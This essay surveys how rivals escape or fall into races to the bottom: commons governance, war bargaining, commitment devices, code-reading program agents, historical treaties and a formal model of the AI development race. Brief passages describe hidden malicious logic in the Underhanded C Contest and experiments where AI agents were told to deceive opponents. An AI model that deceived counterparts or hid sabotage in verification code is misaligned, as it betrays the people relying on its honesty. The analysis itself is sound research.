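Hardin thought that herdsmen couldn't save their shared pasture by themselves. He saw only two remedies, private ownership and state control, and expected that either would have to be imposed by force. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) argued that he had overlooked a third remedy, in which people who share a resource write and enforce their own rules.

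Elinor Ostrom began by showing that the case for an outside authority takes a lot for granted. In her version of the herders' game, each herder earns 10 if both graze moderately and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. An authority that always fines overgrazers 2 units makes restraint the better choice. But if the authority judges correctly only 70% of the time, it fines 30% of restrained herders and misses 30% of overgrazers. A herder with a restrained neighbour then expects 9.4 from restraint and 9.6 from overgrazing. Both overgraze, and the fines leave them worse off than they were with no authority. For a 2-unit fine to make restraint the better choice, the authority must be right more than 75% of the time. At 70% accuracy, a fine above 2.5 units would also work, but innocent herders would lose more when wrongly fined.

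Real governments have made such mistakes. Ostrom writes that officials in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India nationalised forests that villages had long managed with some restraint. The governments employed too few foresters and paid them so little that many took bribes, so forests that once had limited access became open to anyone.

Her best-known example of the alternative is the inshore fishery at Alanya, on the Turkish coast. In the early 1970s about 100 fishers were competing for the best spots, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative spent more than ten years working out a better system by trial and error. They named and listed every usable site, spaced so that nets at one didn't block fish from reaching the next. Each September the licensed fishers drew lots for a starting position. They then moved one site east each day until January, and one site west each day after that,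 so that everyone had an equal chance at the migrating fish.

With the rotation, monitoring took almost no effort. A fisher whose turn it was at a good site would be there early, so anyone who sneaked in would meet the person most determined to throw him out. The fishers settled the few violations in the local coffeehouse. According to SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, the agreement wasn't legally binding, but people who broke it faced social sanctions and sometimes threats of violence.

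Alanya is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Ostrom judged the fishers' system "fragile" because it did not limit how many people could fish, although Assadi says the fishers limited the number of licences. She also found that two other Turkish fisheries, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, had failed to solve the same problem. Alanya's fishers also relied partly on the state. A national law gave cooperatives authority over local arrangements, and the fishers left a signed copy of each year's list with the mayor and the police. SES Library's contributors could find no later information on how the system fared. Mountain villages in Switzerland and Japan, where farmers have protected common land for centuries, are better evidence that such arrangements can last.

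Some evidence also suggests that such agreements can do better than the remedies Hardin proposed. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) compares grasslands in one ecological zone spanning three countries. Mongolia let herders keep their traditional group ownership and seasonal migrations, and about a tenth of its pasture was degraded. In the Russian part, where the state had set up permanent collective farms, the figure was about three-quarters. In China, which had tried collectives and then divided the land among households, it was more than a third. The three countries differ in other ways, so ownership may not explain the whole gap.

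### From villages to great powers

Ostrom looked for specific rules that all the successful communities shared and found none. She did find eight broader features of institutions that had lasted. Some of them would be easier than others to reproduce among states or civilisations:

| Principle | In a village or fishery | Among states or civilisations |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource | Possible among a few great powers, hard once anyone can launch a spacecraft |
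| Rules that suit local conditions | Limits match the fish, water or land | Possible, but harder for technologies that change quickly |
| A say in the rules | Users can help to change them | Normal in treaties, though weak states have little influence |
| Monitoring | Users watch one another, or hire someone who answers to them | Difficult for secret laboratories, and very slow between stars |
| Graduated penalties | A first offence brings a small fine | Possible until an offence becomes decisive |
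| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A coffeehouse or local court | Courts usually need the consent of both sides |
| Freedom to organise | The government leaves users alone | Nobody above them can forbid it, or help them |
| Nested layers | Small groups work within larger ones | Possible |

In her comparison, the institutions she judged robust met every principle that applied to them, while those that clearly failed met at most three. She had derived the principles partly from the successes, so the failures are more informative.

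Monitoring and graduated penalties work together. Ostrom thinks that most users promise to keep the rules as long as most others do. Someone who gets away with breaking a rule several times learns that others could too, and as more people stop complying, those who still obey have less reason to. Regular monitoring prevents this. Small penalties for first offences are more forgiving than permanent retaliation, so a mistake or an emergency doesn't destroy the arrangement.

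All her cases are within single countries, and the largest involves about 15,000 users. Even so, *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that they are relevant to cooperation between states, because the logic is the same. Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, concludes that most of the principles carry over, with some changes, to global resources and to the risks of new technologies. States have also cooperated to protect a shared resource, most famously when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Great powers should find cooperation easier than villagers do in one respect, because there are so few of them.

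Rivals in the long-run future would have much more at stake than the fishers at Alanya, who assign fishing spots by lottery, and would find it harder to keep new parties out. A rush of newcomers could overwhelm the Alanya lottery. An agreement among a civilisation's first thousand settlers, or among minds that can copy themselves, would have the same weakness unless it also limited who could be created or who could leave.

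### Why rational rivals fight

Rivals often fail, puzzlingly, to reach agreements that would benefit them both. Suppose that two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each, that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and that each would suffer losses worth 10 from the fighting, whoever won. On average, the first would gain 50 from a war and the second 30. Any peaceful division that gives the first country between 50 and 70 is better for both than war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that such bargains exist under very broad conditions, so anyone who explains a war between rational states has to say why they didn't reach one.

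Fearon finds two good explanations for why states go to war. They have private information that they are tempted to misrepresent, and they can't commit themselves to keep a bargain. He thinks the usual explanation, that no world government exists to stop them, is incomplete because war is costly whether or not anyone forbids it. If he is right, the lack of a central authority leads to war only through these two problems, and rivals who could solve them wouldn't need a ruler. The exceptions are parties that enjoy fighting for its own sake and agents like Carlsmith's locusts, who would refuse any bargain.

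Leaders' mistakes can also make a bargain harder to find. Assadi suggests that the First World War might not have happened if the leaders of Germany, Austria and Russia had realised that it would be a total war. Better advice, perhaps from AI assistants, could help. Growing wealth might also make bargains easier to find. Rich neighbours have more to steal, but people who already have plenty usually care less about getting more. This tendency is human, though, and the minds that make decisions in the far future may not share it.

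### Proving strength without giving it away

In the example, both countries agree on the odds. If instead each privately believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 from a war, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. They could compare evidence, but each gains by exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight, and each knows the other has the same incentive. Revealing the truth can also make a country more vulnerable. The United States, for example, might be unable to prove that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike without helping an enemy find them.

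Assadi suggests that cryptography might help. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a country could use one to show that its forces exceed some threshold without disclosing where they are or how they work. But the proof applies only to the data fed into it. A government could prove that its records list fifty submarines when it has only thirty, so someone still has to check the records against the actual fleet.

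Lie detection could reveal how determined a leader is, which cryptography can't. Present methods are unreliable, but if better ones appeared, a president could prove she was telling the truth when she said her country would fight over an island, and the other side could back down without a war. Assadi also raises the more speculative possibility that artificial decision-makers could show one another what they are thinking. Even a perfect lie detector would only establish what a leader intends today, so a rival still wouldn't know what her successor will want in twenty years.

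People already make an effort to be trusted, for example by protecting their reputations or letting auditors check their accounts, so future actors may well pay for tools like these. But technology can also make deception easier, and Assadi thinks it would be a mistake to be very confident about which effect will be stronger in the long run.

### Making promises hold

The commitment problem remains even if both sides know everything. Suppose the two countries agree to divide the territory 60–40. The larger share makes the first country stronger, and it may soon demand more. The second can foresee this and may prefer to fight now. Fearon explains preventive war in the same way. A rising power would gladly promise not to exploit its future strength against a declining one, but it can't make the promise binding.

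He also considers prizes that can't be divided, such as a throne, but finds them a weaker explanation for war because the parties could take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems. Two powers could draw lots for a decisive weapon, and both might prefer that to war. But the loser would then have reason to attack before the winner had built it, because nothing could hold the winner to a promise of mercy afterwards.

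One remedy is a deposit that each side forfeits if it cheats. Assadi cites a proposal by Jon Hovi and others that countries signing environmental treaties should place large sums in escrow with a third party, and he sees no reason in principle why peace treaties couldn't work the same way. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a deposit works like the outsider's fine, so anything above 2 points is enough if cheating is always detected. If it is detected only a quarter of the time, the deposit has to be more than 8 points. Escrow therefore reduces the need for patience but still depends on detection. It also needs a holder that neither side can rob or bully. Software that holds funds without a bank already exists, though so far its main users are criminals. Escrow would fail if the prize for cheating included control of all the world's money, because no deposit could outweigh that.

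Rivals might instead build an enforcer together. Bostrom and Shulman have suggested that rivals could design robots to carry out a treaty automatically. Assadi calls these robots "treaty bots". Each side would have to trust a machine that its opponent had helped to build.

The 2015 Underhanded C Contest illustrates how hard it could be to verify agreements between rivals. Entrants write programs that look innocent to expert readers but contain hidden malicious code. That year the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, on an imaginary disarmament treaty. Inspectors would measure an object that its owner described as a warhead and compare the result with a trusted reference. To protect secrets, the software would report only "yes" or "no". Contestants had to write software that worked properly in tests but accepted fakes in real inspections, so that a country could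 get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it compared, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass.

Assadi reports a suggestion that this trick might have failed in a programming language that allows formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. But the two sides could still misunderstand their specification, and one could exploit that.

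A treaty machine strong enough to overpower its makers would also be close to what Bostrom calls a singleton, even if it enforced only one rule. MacAskill's Forethought essay describes a version in which each country instead gives its own military and police AI systems the goal of upholding the treaty. Each country would have to verify that all of the others' systems really had that goal, which would require people to understand the inside of AI systems far better than they do now.

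### Agents that can read each other's code

If future decision-makers are computer programs, they may be able to make promises that people can't. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's before it moves. In a program equilibrium, neither player can do better by submitting a different program.

The simplest example is CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate and earn 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Cooperation holds in a single round without any threat of later punishment, so it could in principle survive a prize that ends the game. But one extra space in the opponent's code makes CliqueBot defect, even if the two programs would always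 act alike.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a more flexible program, FairBot, which looks at how its opponent will behave rather than how the opponent's code is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system never proves anything false.

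It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, since each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that they cooperate. It says that if one can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", then the statement itself is provable. Take the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If it is provable, each of them will find the proof and cooperate, which makes it true. That reasoning can itself be turned into a proof, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable, and both programs cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier proof that two FairBots still cooperate when they can check only proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough.

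Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so the ability to read each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. In practice, programs have also been bad at analysing each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which this analysis was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

Language models have made reading a rival's code more practical. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden and 84% when every label in the code was scrambled. Newer models would probably do better. But the programs came from a public library,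 whereas a rival with a lot at stake would write code meant to mislead.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had AI agents write programs to play against one another, with the same 5, 3, 1 and 0 payoffs used here. Some agents had instructions to earn as much as possible, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. The agents could inspect their opponents' previous programs and revise their own. The researchers then used the average scores to model a population in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated game, in which players moved around a grid collecting coins, the agents that simply maximised their own score took over completely. Both games had only two players, and each player could see all of its opponent's code.

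Duclaux and colleagues studied programs with less information than that. In their model, each program receives only a set of probabilities about which program it is facing. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could be sustained in equilibrium and the amount that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population. Partial information can therefore help, and together the findings suggest that selection favours cooperation in some games when agents have enough information about one another.

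Some futurists go much further and expect advanced AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly, because they could show one another their code and alter themselves to ensure they keep their promises. Assadi is not convinced, because today's leading systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training rather than on written instructions. Such a system might understand itself no better than people understand their own brains, and a rival would learn little from seeing the numbers.

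Systems might redesign themselves to be easier to read in order to attract partners, even if this made them somewhat less efficient. They would still have to prove that the version they showed was the one making decisions, and that nobody would replace it after the agreement began. Two FairBots avoid this problem only because the rules of their game guarantee that each reads the program it is playing against.

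## What past races to the bottom show

People and governments have never been able to read one another's source code, so they have had to look for other ways out of races to the bottom, and often they haven't found one. The oldest race for which we have good evidence is the spread of farming, which took thousands of years and which nobody managed to stop.

### How farmers replaced foragers

People invented farming independently in at least seven parts of the world. *Property Rights, Warfare and the Neolithic Transition* (Rowthorn and Seabright, 2010) puts the speed of its spread across Europe at about a kilometre a year. Archaeologists long argued over whether groups learned farming from their neighbours or farmers themselves moved in. Ancient DNA has shown that, in most of Europe, farmers moved in.

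Some of the best evidence comes from Denmark, where Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues studied skeletons spanning 7,300 years (*100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*, 2024). For more than four millennia the foragers stayed genetically much the same, even as their tools changed. Then, about 5,900 years ago, people descended largely from Anatolian farmers arrived, and the local population contributed little ancestry to later generations. Diets switched from seafood to crops and livestock at about the same time. A man buried at Dragsholm had forager ancestry but a farmer's diet and grave goods, so at least a few locals joined the newcomers.

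Farming had reached Central Europe more than a thousand years earlier and then halted short of Denmark. Allentoft and colleagues suggest that the rich coast fed a dense population of foragers, who may also have been used to fighting. If so, the foragers had a defensive advantage that lasted a thousand years. The farmers who replaced them kept the land for only about a thousand years before people with ancestry from the steppe north of the Black Sea replaced them. Some populations elsewhere were not replaced. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* found that one around the lower Dnipro in Ukraine survived through the whole period.

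### What farming cost

Early farmers' skeletons are often shorter than those of earlier foragers, which suggests worse food or more disease in childhood. But farmers and foragers had different ancestors, so some of the gap could be genetic. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) therefore compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their DNA predicted. Relative to that prediction, early farmers were 3.8 cm shorter than the foragers before them. A fuller adjustment for ancestry cut the gap to 2.8 cm, which chance could plausibly explain.

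Other studies mostly agree. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examined 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found stunted growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found falling stature in 14 analyses from several continents, though height held steady or rose in some regions. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that a growing number of studies find foragers and farmers differed less than scholars once thought.

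Farmers may also have had to work harder for their food. Bowles and Bogaard (2023), in *Can Marshall plus Malthus explain the evolution of ancient societies?*, describe a comparison in which five foraging populations obtained about 60% more calories per hour of work than fifteen populations that farmed without ploughs or draft animals. These were mostly recent populations, so the figure is only a rough guide to the Stone Age.

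### Why no one could have chosen otherwise

Rowthorn and Seabright use a model to explain why people would have taken up farming even if it made them worse off. In the model, farming creates something worth stealing. Foragers can flee into the forest when attacked, but farmers would lose their houses and grain stores, so they have to spend time building walls and guarding herds. Once they can defend themselves, they can also raid their neighbours, who then need defences too.

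Suppose that two groups both hunt and farm, and a slightly better farming technique becomes available. For one setting of the model, the resulting changes in food consumption, per unit of improvement in farming productivity, are as follows, with the row group's change first:

| | Neighbour refuses | Neighbour adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse** | 0, 0 | −2.87, 2.51 |
| **Adopt** | 2.51, −2.87 | −0.36, −0.36 |

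In the model, adopting farming is a prisoner's dilemma. Each group eats more if it farms, whatever the other does, but when both farm, both eat less than if neither did. The loss is temporary, because once farming becomes productive enough, further improvements outweigh the extra burden of defence.

A pact to refuse farming would have had to cover every band within reach of every other, including bands that had never met. Stone Age people had no way to negotiate such a pact, let alone enforce it. The geographer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, since nobody chose it.

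Some economists think people did choose farming, at least at the start. In *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, Matranga argues that they did so because of the seasons. Imagine a band that finds 1.5 units of food in summer and 0.6 in winter by moving between a hill and a valley. If it settles on the hill and stores food, it loses the valley's winter food but can eat 1 unit in each season. That is 2 units a year instead of 2.1, but people who fear winter famine would reasonably prefer it. Once settled beside their granaries, such bands would find it much easier to begin planting. Matranga finds that places where the gap between summer and winter temperatures was 8°C larger took up farming about 1,000 years earlier. On this account, farmers were shorter because they had accepted less food in exchange for a steadier supply, and no trap is needed to explain why they began farming.

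Another theory is that a cold, dry spell led to farming by crowding foragers into the few good sites left, where extra hunting and gathering brought in little. Bowles and Bogaard object that in south-west Asia regular cultivation began more than a millennium after that spell ended. Population growth could also have left later farmers hungrier than their foraging ancestors without any arms race, if farming first raised living standards and the extra food then went to extra children. *Spread of the cycles* adds that societies could return to foraging where there were few people, and that some did.

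These theories are compatible, because a band might settle because it feared winter, and its descendants might then be unable to go back to foraging. The case for competition is strongest for how farming spread. In Denmark, farming arrived when other people took over the foragers' land, not because the foragers chose to adopt it. It is much less certain whether the farmers were stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, since nobody can measure how much work Stone Age bands put into defence. Ditches and walls such as those at Jericho show only that some bands put in a great deal.

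### Competing for companies

Modern governments compete for investment by cutting taxes on profits. The OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2025* (2025) reports that the average statutory rate, the headline rate before deductions and special deals, fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.7% in 2019. That average includes many countries outside the OECD, whose members are mostly rich. OECD figures show a larger fall among members, from 32.3% in 2000 to 24.1% in 2025.

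Corporate tax rates then stopped falling. The OECD's *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026) reports that the average rate stayed at about 21.2% from 2020 to 2026. The earlier cuts did not ruin public finances. Across 135 jurisdictions, corporate taxes raised 3.5% of GDP on average in 2023, more than before the pandemic. In low-income countries they rose from 0.8% of GDP in 2000 to 3.1%. Governments might have raised more at the old rates, but competition has not driven their corporate tax revenue close to zero.

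More than 140 governments have tried to limit tax competition with a global minimum tax on corporate groups with annual revenues of at least €750 million. If a group pays less than 15% on its profits in some country, that country can collect the difference. If it doesn't, another country where the group operates may be able to. A tax haven that charges 5% would then save the group nothing and lose the revenue to a foreign treasury. The agreement needs no world tax authority, because each government has a selfish reason to collect the difference.

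Some of the countries that gained most from low taxes now profit from the global minimum tax. The Irish Times' *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that Ireland expects €5 billion from it in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) discusses a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls. Saudi Arabia will introduce its own 15% minimum tax in January 2027 (Ata, 2026, *Saudi Arabia to introduce 15% minimum tax on multinational companies from 2027*).

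The minimum tax has a large gap, however. In January 2026 the participating governments agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits earned outside their borders, though the groups still owe any minimum tax charged where they earn the profits. The United States had threatened retaliation, and no one could overrule it. Speck also asks whether countries will start competing through tax incentives and looser regulation instead.

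It isn't clear how much the minimum tax has helped keep rates steady. Regfollower (2024) reports the OECD's suggestion that governments stopped cutting rates because they expected the tax. That is possible, but the average had levelled off by 2021, and the first countries began applying the tax only in 2024. Governments may instead have already cut rates as far as they wanted to.

### Do dirty factories move?

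Governments could compete in the same way by weakening environmental rules. They would have good reason to do so only if firms move to countries where polluting costs less. Economists call the idea that firms do this the pollution haven hypothesis.

Early research found little sign that strict environmental rules drive industry elsewhere. *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Adam Jaffe and colleagues, 1995) reviewed the American evidence and concluded that any effects were small or hard to detect. One difficulty is that places with a lot of industry often adopt strict rules because of it, which can make the rules look harmless to industry. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Arik Levinson and M. Scott Taylor, 2008) used methods designed to deal with such problems and found that the American industries whose pollution-control costs rose most also saw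 the largest increases in net imports from Canada and Mexico.

Lead recycling is one example. The United States tightened its limit on airborne lead in 2009. In *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (2022), Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found that exports of used batteries to Mexico then rose sharply, and that babies' health worsened near Mexican recycling plants.

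But most industries aren't like lead recycling. A review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato (2017), *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, found that environmental rules do affect trade and where plants are located, but mainly in a few energy-intensive or polluting industries. Wages, transport and access to customers usually matter more. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker (2018), in *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?*, found that US factory emissions of the main air pollutants fell by 60% between 1990 and 2008 while output grew, mostly because factories made the same kinds of goods more cleanly rather than because production moved abroad.

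The political scientist David Vogel argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that trade can push standards upwards. His best-known example is California, which had stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Carmakers wanted to keep selling in such a large market, so they built cleaner cars. Other states then adopted California's limits, and in 1990 Congress brought national standards closer to them. Companies that have already paid to meet a strict rule may also lobby to extend it, since it burdens competitors who haven't. Vogel called this upward pressure the "California effect" and contrasted it with the "Delaware effect", in which states attract business by loosening their rules, as Delaware is often accused of doing with company law.

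The California effect depends on a big, rich market where people already want high standards. It also works best for rules about the product itself. A border inspector can test a car's exhaust but can't tell from a shirt whether the factory that made it polluted a river.

### Saving the ozone layer

In the 1970s chemists realised that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Every country would suffer from thinner ozone, whoever released the gas. In 1987 a group of governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to cut their use of CFCs by only half. Later amendments banned CFCs and extended the treaty to other chemicals, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

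The Montreal Protocol is the clearest success among agreements between states. The UN Environment Programme reported in January 2023 that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the banned ozone-depleting substances. Because these chemicals stay in the atmosphere for decades, scientists don't expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until about 2066. Assadi counts the campaign against CFCs as evidence that states can coordinate without a higher authority.

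Restraint was unusually cheap, though. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying would cost the country $21 billion over the long run. It put the benefits, mainly from avoided skin cancers, at about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined in and $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone. If those figures were even roughly right, the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma, because the benefits of cutting its own emissions exceeded the costs whatever other countries did. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes they could sell.

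Poorer countries had less to gain, so the treaty gave them extra time and money. It also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. A country that refused to join would lose access to both supplies and aid.

The treaty has survived at least one serious case of cheating. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They detected the rise by measuring the air, without inspecting factories. Wind carried some of the gas across the sea to monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, whose data helped other scientists trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back.

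### Battleships and germs

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were starting an expensive race to build battleships. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they and two smaller naval powers agreed to scrap ships, stop building new battleships for ten years and accept these limits on their battle fleets:

| Country | Limit (tons) |
|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 |
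| Britain | 525,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 |
| France | 175,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 |

Private information mattered less than usual in the talks. A battleship takes years to build in a large shipyard, so it was hard to hide one for long. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams and knew how small a share Tokyo would accept if pressed.

For over a decade the treaty did much of what it was meant to do. But the navies began competing in cruisers, which were too small for its limits to cover, and another treaty in 1930 had to cap those too. Many Japanese officers resented their fleet being held to three-fifths the size of the American one. After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, its government increasingly wanted to act freely in East Asia. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan then began building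 the two largest battleships in history and kept their size secret.

Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty openly and legally, so the ability to detect violations didn't save the agreement. The other powers could respond only by building more ships themselves. Countries content with the balance of power in 1922 had good reason to stay in the treaty, but Japan hoped to dominate the western Pacific.

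The Biological Weapons Convention failed in the opposite way. It opened for signature in 1972 and banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons, but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research.

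In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The full scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992. Governments later spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the convention still has no inspections.

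Yet the United States didn't restart its own programme, even though it suspected the Soviet Union of cheating. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. They were unpredictable, and a country with thousands of nuclear warheads had little use for them. The United States held back because it gave up so little by doing so, even though the treaty provided no means of detecting or punishing violations.

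### What separates the escapes from the failures

| Case | Parties | Could others see cheating? | Cost of restraint | Prize for the winner | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Countless bands | No agreement existed | Often the loss of one's land | The neighbours' land | None | The race ran its course |
| Corporate tax | Over 140 governments | Largely, through company accounts | Moderate | Some extra investment | Other governments collect the tax | Rates steady since about 2020 |
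| CFCs | Nearly every state | Yes, in air samples | Low | Small | Trade limits and aid | Nearly complete phase-out |
| Battleships | Five states | Yes, for large ships | High for Japan | Control of the western Pacific | None beyond rearming | Collapse after 14 years |
| Germ weapons | Most states, in time | Poorly | Low for the United States | Uncertain | Almost none | Secret Soviet violation for two decades |

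The five-state treaty on battleships collapsed, while nearly two hundred states managed to phase out CFCs, even though cooperation is supposed to be easier in small groups. The number of parties probably matters less than whether one of them can make the agreement fail by staying out. The battleship treaty could not work without Japan, but a tax haven that stays out of the minimum tax only gives up revenue.

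Monitoring rivals was essential for catching the CFC-11 producers, and the lack of it let the Soviet programme grow for years. But monitoring isn't enough either, because it can't stop a state from leaving a treaty openly.

The outcomes correlate better with how much each side gave up by holding back and how much it could gain by competing. The CFC ban held where substitutes were affordable and no country could gain much by cheating. Japan abandoned its treaty once it began to want something the treaty ruled out. Foragers faced higher stakes, since a band that fell behind could lose its territory for good. This pattern fits the theory of repeated games, in which the threat of retaliation deters less as the chance of a decisive win grows.

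None of these cases involved a world government, so they are not evidence of how well one would work. The two most successful agreements made outsiders worse off than members. Participants applied the penalties themselves, as did the fishers Ostrom studied. This works poorly when a participant is too powerful to penalise, as the American exemption from the minimum tax shows.

Five cases can't establish a general law, particularly when the favourable conditions tend to occur together. CFCs were cheap to replace, easy to detect and useless for conquest, so we can't tell from history which of these mattered most. The cases offer little encouragement about races in which the prize is large and progress is hidden, but few of them closely resemble such a race.

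### Centuries and millions of years

The Montreal Protocol came into force in 1989. If it had a 7% chance of collapsing each year, it would still have had about a 7% chance of lasting the 37 years to 2026, so its survival so far doesn't rule out a failure rate that would almost certainly end it in the long run. An agreement with even a 1% chance of collapse per *century* would have about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and almost no chance of lasting a million.

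The same record is equally poor evidence that traps last forever. Farming's damage to health faded over several thousand years as farming methods improved, but few improvements would remain at technological maturity.

Modern experience may also make competition look weaker than it is. Assadi notes that many countries regulate nuclear power more strictly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more of it might make them richer. Constitutions and religious customs can also last for centuries without giving anyone an obvious advantage. If competition were as powerful as the pessimists fear, we would expect such practices to be disappearing.

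His answer is that technology has been changing too fast for selection to remove them. Farmers, by contrast, had roughly the same advantage over foragers for thousands of years and ended up with nearly all the land they could use. If technology one day stops changing, a much smaller advantage could have much longer to take effect.

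## The race to build AI and competition among AI systems

The race to build advanced AI may offer an enormous prize, and much of the work happens out of sight. Both features made earlier races hard to stop. The race could go wrong in two ways. Developers might cut corners on safety to finish first, and cause a disaster that none of them wanted. Or they might build systems that work as intended, and people might then gradually lose their influence because firms and governments that rely on AI outcompete those that rely on people. A treaty among developers could prevent the disaster, but people could still lose their influence a few years later.

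### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race as a game simple enough to solve. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

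Whether that AI works depends only on the winner's safety level. At a safety level of 0.8, for example, the AI has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

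Suppose there are two teams, *e* and *µ* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. If both choose the same safety level *s*, each wins half the time. If one team then lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A win is worth *s* to it and a loss is worth nothing, so it gains about 0.01 × *s*. But the wins it would have had anyway, half of all races, are now one percentage point more likely to end in disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss whenever *s* is above one half, so both teams keep cutting safety until they reach one half.

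Each team still wins half the time, as it would have if both had taken every precaution, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50% and each team's expected payoff has fallen from a half to a quarter.

With *n* teams that are equally ignorant, the same reasoning gives

*s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both make everyone less careful. The model has separate formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When *µ* is 1, the chance of disaster is:

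| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability, and finds it low, has to skimp on safety to have any chance of winning. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the race is more dangerous the closer the runner-up is to the leader. To overtake a leader whose capability is 0.3 higher, the runner-up needs a safety level at least 0.3 below the leader's. At an enmity of 1, that is worth doing if the leader's safety level is above 0.3, so the leader drops to 0.3 to stay in front.

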